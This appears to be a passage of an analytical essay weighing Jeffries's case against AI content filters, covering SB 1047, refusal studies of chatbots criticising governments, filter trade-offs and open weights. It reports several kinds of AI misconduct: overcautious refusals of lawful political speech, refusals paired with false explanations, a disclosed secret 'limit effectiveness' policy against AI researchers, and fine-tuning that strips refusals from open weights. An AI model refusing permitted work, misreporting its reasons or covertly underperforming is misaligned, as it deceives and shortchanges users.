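Some misuses can be foreseen, though Jeffries is right that nobody can foresee them all. Eshoo identified pornography of real people as a misuse within a month of Stable Diffusion's release, and that abuse then grew enormously. Murati, whom Jeffries cites in support, was asked whether it was too soon for regulators to get involved and replied, "It's not too early", according to Mollman (2023).

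### Guardrails and self-driving cars

Despite the essay's anger, Jeffries accepts some restrictions. He recalls that when ChatGPT appeared, people tricked it, attacked it and mocked its mistakes on social media. He calls them an unpaid testing team, because OpenAI used what they found to improve the model and "build better guardrail code around it". He also thinks that makers of self-driving cars should meet higher standards of risk assessment and interpretability (engineers' ability to work out why a system acts as it does), because such a car can kill someone. But he objects when lawmakers put a social media recommendation algorithm in the same "high risk" class.

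Jeffries praises guardrails but also calls filtered models castrated. These positions are hard to reconcile, since guardrails are a large part of what makes a hosted chatbot decline a request. He could answer that he objects to filtered models only when people have no alternative, so a company may filter its own product as it likes if anyone can download an unfiltered one. Much of the essay supports this reading. He complains that people will be "forced" to use closed models, and he never demands that OpenAI remove ChatGPT's restrictions. He could also say that OpenAI built these guardrails in response to real rather than imagined abuse.

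That is a reasonable position, and much milder than his language suggests. It also makes his case depend on open weights rather than on any particular filter. His rule for cars follows his 2022 approach to killing machines, which was to judge how strictly to treat a system by its purpose. This principle gives little guidance about a general-purpose chatbot, which one person may use for recipes and another for fraud.

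### Opponents with different aims

Jeffries describes the enemies of open-source AI as a "loosely knit" group and calls most of them well-intentioned extremists. He accuses the founder of the AI company Inflection of wanting to outlaw advanced open-source work, and he links effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. He also attacks the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. The group, whose members want quite different things, also includes people who filter "misinformation".

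Suppose one company hosts a chatbot that swears, tells racist jokes and writes pornography, but that nobody can use to design a weapon. Another company publishes the weights of a polite model that can help design one after some fine-tuning. People who campaign against bias and abuse will object mainly to the rude chatbot, while people who fear extinction will object mainly to the polite model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* explains the second objection. Anyone can download and change an open model, so its creator can't permanently secure it against terrorists or a loss of human control, however polite the model is.

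An established AI company may dislike both products simply because they compete with its own. Some evidence supports Jeffries on this point. A former OpenAI employee told Kahn that talk of safety often seemed "a fig leaf for business concerns", and pointed out that OpenAI dropped its limits on access to the image generator DALL-E 2 as soon as rivals appeared. OpenAI replied that careful testing had made it confident in its safety systems. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that critics asked similar questions when the French start-up Mistral, which had begun as an open-source lab, kept its largest model closed in early 2024.

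A commercial motive doesn't make a safety argument false, any more than Jeffries's job at Stability made his October 2022 post false. But mixing the two lets him answer the people he finds easiest to ridicule. He spends pages on extinction and very little on abuse. Malcolm thought the essay very important but pointed out that it omitted one of the biggest obstacles to open-source AI, the use of people's disgust at AI-generated sexualised images of children to push for regulation.

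### SB 1047 and the May 2024 post

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). In a post on X on 26 May 2024, Jeffries accused Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, of concealing its real aims. Jeffries said these were to reserve advanced AI for a few companies under a special agency, to destroy open-source AI, and to make developers answer forever for "any misuse or crime" committed with their models.

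He quoted two passages as proof. One required developers to be able to shut down a model, including "all copies and derivative models", on computers in the possession of "a person". He took this to mean any person, which was a natural reading and raised a serious objection. If he was right, developers could not publish a model's weights and comply, because they cannot shut down copies on strangers' computers.

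The other passage, a definition, counted a dangerous ability as a "hazardous capability" even if it emerged only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. Jeffries concluded that a model's original maker is liable if somebody fine-tunes it into something dangerous, but the quoted words only specify which abilities a developer should consider. For an open model, it makes sense to include those that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Jeffries also left out the preceding paragraph of the definition, which lists the abilities in question.

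LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five more amended versions of the bill after he wrote, dated between 5 June and 22 August. By September the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That limit removed most of his first objection. The bill also covered only models that cost at least $100 million and passed a very high threshold of computing power, plus derivatives on which somebody had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Hobbyists who fine-tune image generators at home spend far less than that.

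His worry about derivatives held up better. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, the policy writer Dean Ball complained that developers still had to take reasonable care that other people's fine-tunes wouldn't cause a "critical harm". Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* said Meta's lawyers might easily have judged large open models too risky to release. So Jeffries had good reason to fear for frontier open models. But "any misuse or crime" was badly wrong, because a critical harm meant something like help with an attack on vital infrastructure, and the bill wasn't about fake nudes, rude jokes or false claims about politics.

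He had less reason to call Hendrycks a liar. Hendrycks had put the chance that AI kills everyone at 80 percent, a figure that From the New World's *Need to Know* also gives. Someone who believes that has an obvious motive to support the bill and doesn't need a hidden one. Ball opposed the bill from the start, but he believed its supporters when they called it a bare minimum.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. A few days earlier he had spoken about a "chilling effect" on open source, but his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) instead argues that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, which is close to what Jeffries had said about self-driving cars. But the warning about small models could justify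 a law that covers much more open-source AI than SB 1047 would have.

None of this made the bill a form of censorship. The closest connection is an argument in From the New World that liability forces companies to "fight and censor their own customers". Broad liability could have that effect, but if liability covered only catastrophes, a cautious company would mostly block requests about weapons and cyberattacks and would have no legal reason to block an off-colour joke.

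### Company rules and censorship

Jeffries's "filtered web" doesn't need a law like SB 1047. Companies could build it themselves by deciding what their products will produce. One reply is that they are entitled to do so. A newspaper that rejects a letter hasn't silenced its author, and a chatbot that refuses to write a racist joke doesn't stop the user from writing one. Forcing a company to produce whatever its customers request would itself restrict freedom.

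Much of the work on AI ethics also concerns people who never use the product, such as job applicants rejected by a biased system, or abused children whom police struggle to find among synthetic images. One researcher told Tech Brew (2024) that many of those images come from open models. Restrictions meant to protect such people may be clumsy, but they aren't paternalistic. The attitude that Jeffries mocks does exist elsewhere. One critic quoted by Fortune argued that persuasive AI could be dangerous to children and to people "with low AI literacy". This is ordinary caution when applied to children, but it comes close to saying that some adults can't be trusted with a persuasive text.

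A serious reply to the point about company freedom appeared in July 2023, a few months before Jeffries's essay. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that whoever controls a secret model through which people get and produce all their information can shape their beliefs and "censor whatever you please". Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, reached many of Jeffries's conclusions in less abusive language. He would regulate risky uses of AI and require disclosure when somebody connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and he thought licensing developers would only entrench the biggest ones.

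In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel explain how a few companies could narrow speech with little help from the law. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so users have few providers to choose from, and governments can pressure those providers with fines or quieter threats. In the United States, Section 230 largely protects social media platforms from liability for what users post, but it may not protect a company whose own model writes the text. That gives the company a reason to block too much. For example, they note that people can share lock-picking diagrams on Instagram, while ChatGPT refuses to explain the subject. They also report that before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures. The instruction guarded against wrong answers, which do real damage, but it also withheld correct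 ones.

They define censorship very broadly, as any intentional suppression of content by a state or a company. That would include a spam filter, and they accept that censorship isn't always objectionable. Calling a rule censorship therefore doesn't establish that it is wrong. One still has to ask what the rule blocks, whether users can find the material elsewhere and whether anyone can challenge the decision.

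The comedian Lenny Bruce was convicted of obscenity for his routines in the 1960s and is now celebrated. Leading AI systems still treated his material as "harmful", according to an article by Jacob Mchangama and Jules White excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated*. Anyone can find the routines online, so a single refusal does little harm. Refusals would do more harm if most people wrote and searched through three or four chatbots with the same rules, and a young comedian could get no help with anything Bruce might have said. How often chatbots refuse harmless requests needs to be measured, but the danger exists even if no official orders the refusals.

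Public criticism can lead a company to correct mistakes that people can see. In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, admitted that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Users could see and post those pictures, but they can't see what a developer left out of the training data, and they may not notice when an answer omits something.

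Open weights help with this because people who dislike a model's rules can change them, and Jeffries would say they solve it. But Wang and Göksel point out that popular open models don't fully disclose how their makers chose the training data. DeepSeek's Chinese models are available to download, yet they still avoid questions about Tiananmen Square. A skilled user can train the refusal away, but most people will use the model as it comes, with the official talking points still in it.

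## 2025 and 2026: what tests of refusals show

Jeffries seems to have published little about refusals or content filters since January 2025. His essays for Freethink that year mostly defend technology in general. In *Technophobia has a body count*, he argued that good regulation slows innovation only slightly and "demands proof of harms in advance", and that people overlook what is lost when inventions never arrive. Most of his examples concern nuclear power, stem cells and genetically modified crops, although he also dismisses "fantasy fears of AI killing us all".

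Under this standard, a company could easily justify blocking fake nudes, but it would struggle to prove that a rude limerick about a prime minister hurts anybody. The standard works badly for rare disasters, because there might be no proof that a chatbot can help someone start an epidemic until someone has used one to do it.

In *A memo from the future*, Jeffries partly credited past golden ages to cities' openness to "taboo-breaking ideas". In *A personal assistant for everyone*, he imagined an AI called Gabby that books its owner's restaurants, drafts slides and explains the history of a statue. He called invasion of privacy the biggest potential pitfall and opposed encryption backdoors because weakening encryption to catch a few criminals weakens it for everyone. One could object to broad content filters in much the same way, but he didn't make the connection. He also didn't ask what Gabby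 might decline to explain, which is odd because an assistant that handles everything its owner reads and writes could filter far more than the "filtered web" he feared in 2023.

### Controversial and offensive speech

Jacob Mchangama, who co-wrote the article about Lenny Bruce, does worry that limits built into a few companies' models will carry over into search, email and word processing, as he writes in Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here's why that matters*. His team at the Future of Free Speech project put 268 prompts to popular chatbots. Some asked for Facebook posts for and against letting trans people take part in women's sports, and others for arguments for or against the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a lab. Mchangama says the requested speech was legal in the United States and wasn't hate speech even under the stricter European standard.

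In the first round, most of the chatbots refused very often. When the team repeated the test a year later, most had become less restrictive. DeepSeek was the exception, especially on subjects that are sensitive in China.

The first round supports Jeffries. An adult who asks for the best case for one side of a live dispute isn't harming anyone, and someone preparing for a debate needs arguments they disagree with. His complaint about "misinformation" is also strongest on unsettled questions like the laboratory theory. The second round counts against his prediction that companies would tighten their rules, since most loosened them. But Mchangama doesn't say how large the change was, and companies can tighten their rules again.

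A filter that looks for offensive words can also hinder people who study them. According to Times Higher Education, Google's Gemini Advanced stopped halfway through digitising a Nazi German document for a historian, with a message that it could not complete the task. That may have been an ordinary technical failure. If a filter caused it, the filter was triggered by the words on the page, regardless of why the historian wanted them.

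### Criticism of governments

Refusing to criticise a government is harder to defend than refusing to tell a crude joke, because human rights law gives political speech especially strong protection. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms, tested how ten models from six companies handle requests to criticise governments. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

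For each place, the researchers chose four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. They wrote seven prompts and sent each one five times for every target and model, for a total of 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a response. Two of the prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). On these two, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent of requests about the permissive ones.

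The models differed enormously, as these refusal rates for eight of them show:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Opus 4, which isn't in the table, refused almost half of the requests even for Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States. One Google model refused nothing, while another refused 30 percent of requests about restrictive places, so a single company policy can't easily explain the pattern.

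Users who asked why a model had refused their request would often have received a false explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and one refusal included the claim that the rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what caused a refusal, however confident they sound.

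In other refusals, the models mentioned the danger to people who might use the flyer. If that was the real reason, the refusals were paternalistic in the strict sense, because a Thai protester knows the risk of insulting the king better than a chatbot does and has decided to take it. The models were similarly cautious in their opinions. When they answered yes or no, they were less likely to find good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, and they often cited legal or physical danger. A friend might give the same advice, but it would suit a repressive government to have a chatbot give it to millions of people.

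The gap didn't appear for every kind of request, so the models weren't simply more likely to refuse anything about China or Saudi Arabia. They declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time for both groups of places, and they refused requests for violent material 94 percent of the time for permissive places and 92 percent for restrictive ones.

Taiwan complicates the Board's explanation, which links refusals to restrictive laws. It has strong protection for speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't be the reason, but the models may have learned from their training that anything close to Chinese politics is sensitive, whichever side is being criticized.

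The study can't establish the cause. Writing as a member of the Board, Suzor says in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. Jeffries predicted that chatbots would favour official positions, which the study partly supports. He attributed this to contempt for the public, but the study offers no evidence of that, and the companies may not have considered Cambodian protesters at all.

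The headline figures also rest on two English-language prompts and ten places that the researchers picked. They reached the models through developer services with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, and they told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Ordinary chatbot users might therefore see more refusals than the researchers did. The counting method looks sound, since the automatic classifier agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample. But the researchers counted evasive answers as refusals, including poems that contained no criticism. Companies have also released newer models since the test.

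Social media companies can obey a bad speech law fairly precisely by hiding a post in the country concerned and leaving it up elsewhere. A refusal that a model learned in training isn't limited to one country in this way. The Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address. A business that builds a product on the model may also inherit the refusal without noticing. The Board wants companies to publish the demands they receive from governments and to tell users when a law or official pressure has shaped an answer. Jeffries could accept this without conceding anything, because it would not force any company to produce particular content, such as a limerick.

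In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about a different problem, companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, called that premise speculative and the Board's finding real. The proposal also seems a poor fit for the Board's evidence, since a model that openly declines to write a flyer hasn't distorted a factual answer. And if officials decide which answers count as ideological, they gain some power over what models produce, which Jeffries feared.

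### Why filters block harmless questions

Some refusals follow from the same trade-off that Stability faced when it filtered nude images. A filter against biological weapons has to score each request by how closely it resembles a dangerous one. Many dangerous requests look ordinary, because a student and a would-be attacker may both ask how a virus enters a cell, and the attacker has good reason to sound like a student. If the developer wants to miss very few attackers, the filter must also react to weak signs of danger, which many students' requests will contain.

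In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot receives 10 million biology questions, 100 of them dangerous. On a strict setting, its filter catches 99 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. On a loose setting, it catches 80 percent and wrongly blocks 0.05 percent.

| Setting | Dangerous questions blocked | Dangerous questions missed | Harmless questions blocked |
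|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99 | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Loose | 80 | 20 | about 5,000 |

The strict setting stops 19 more dangerous questions and blocks about 95,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each additional dangerous question stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the filter is for. Hardly anyone would block 5,000 harmless requests to stop one more racist joke.

For a weapon, the answer depends on how likely a missed question is to lead to an attack, which nobody knows. If one missed question in 100,000 led to an attack that killed 10,000 people, the strict setting would save a life for every 50,000 harmless questions it blocked. Most people would probably accept that. If only one in a billion led to such an attack, the setting would block 500 million harmless questions for every life saved, including some from people working on vaccines. Jeffries's point about invisible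 losses is a good one here, because a company will hear about the attack it failed to prevent but may never hear about the experiment a researcher gave up on.

### Claude Fable 5 and help with attacks

Anthropic made this trade-off publicly in 2026. That spring it announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, particularly because of its cybersecurity skills. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*.

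Paying users soon complained that Claude Fable 5 kept switching them to a lesser model when they asked seemingly harmless questions. MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group against online censorship, described a widely cited screenshot in which a user had asked whether the mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell. The group called this a new kind of censorship and quoted David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who accused a leading AI company of dividing users into "haves and the have-nots".

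If the screenshot is genuine, the safeguard made a plain mistake, since that sentence appears in school textbooks, but a few complaints aren't enough to show how often this happened. A downgrade is also milder than a refusal, because a weaker model can explain mitochondria well. It does more harm to a working biologist with a difficult question, who may be paying for Fable because the weaker model can't answer it. Sacks's complaint about unequal access applies more to this biologist than to the person in the screenshot.

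"Censorship" is a strange word for the mitochondria case, because nobody at Anthropic has a reason to suppress a view about how cells produce energy. But someone might well want to suppress a flyer about the king of Thailand.

The charge of paternalism is weaker. A chatbot that declines to help someone break into a hospital's computers is protecting the patients, who haven't agreed to the risk even if the user is a competent adult. A critic can say that the filter blocks too much, or that the same information is in any library. Jeffries made a version of the second argument in 2022, saying that a rogue chemist could always have made poison. But a chemist needs years of training, and a chatbot that replaces some of that training lets more people try. Jeffries also distinguishes uses that injure people from uses that merely shock them, and under that distinction help with an attack would be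 forbidden.

Anthropic had a much weaker case for another of Fable's limits. It disclosed in Fable's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards, that the model would detect requests aimed at developing leading language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported the outcry that followed. Anthropic apologised, said it had made the wrong trade-off and promised to make the limits visible. Willison would have preferred it to drop them altogether.

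A secret limit is worse than an open refusal. Someone who is refused can rephrase the question, complain or use a competitor's product, but a researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer may blame the idea and abandon it. The researcher also pays full price for that answer. Whatever danger Anthropic was trying to prevent, the complaint that companies don't trust their users is fair here, and the company's quick retreat suggests that it saw the problem.

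In June the US government intervened, and a dispute over export controls took Anthropic's models offline. Willison (2026), in *They screwed us*, pointed readers to an Axios account that blamed clashing personalities. Eshoo had requested export controls for Stable Diffusion in 2022, but they work far better against a hosted model, because its owner can switch it off. Jeffries warned in 2023 about depending on hosted models, though he was thinking mainly of companies that change their own rules.

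### Open weights as a way around company rules

The episode gave companies a new reason to defend open models. Microsoft organised an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. It had the support of 235 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, and OpenAI signed later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to dissuade the US government from restricting open models on safety grounds, and thought concern about such restrictions was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

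The letter argues that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because they can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The Oversight Board's results support the last point, since it took an outside test to reveal the uneven refusals. The signatories have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers. thezvi, who was not impressed, discussed the letter at length in *AI #179 Part 2* under the heading "People Just Say Yay Open Weights" and advised most people to skip that part.

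Open weights address the complaint about offensive speech quite well, since a comedian who dislikes a company's rules can use a retrained model instead. Mchangama also wants open models to flourish alongside closed ones, so that no single company becomes a choke point.

But open weights alone don't make a model refuse less. Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models have open weights, and in the Board's test all three refused to criticize restrictive governments far more often than permissive ones. The two models that refused nothing, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, were closed. Open weights reduce refusals only for people who change the model or use a copy someone else has changed.

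The freedom to remove a model's refusals also creates a risk of biological and cyber attacks, as Astral Codex Ten warned. Removing a refusal to mock Xi Jinping restores a lawful freedom, but the same methods can remove a refusal to help attack a power station, and the developer has no way to allow one and prevent the other.

How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. In July, Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends* that the open model Kimi K3 could "stand toe-to-toe" with the leading closed models. That is one programmer's impression rather than a measurement of the gap.

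Rough parity would be excellent news for someone who wants a chatbot without a company's rules about jokes or politics, because they would no longer have to settle for a much weaker model. But a company's filter against cyberattacks would achieve little once people could run a comparable model without one. Even a short delay before then would help if software makers used it to find and repair the weaknesses that such a model could exploit.
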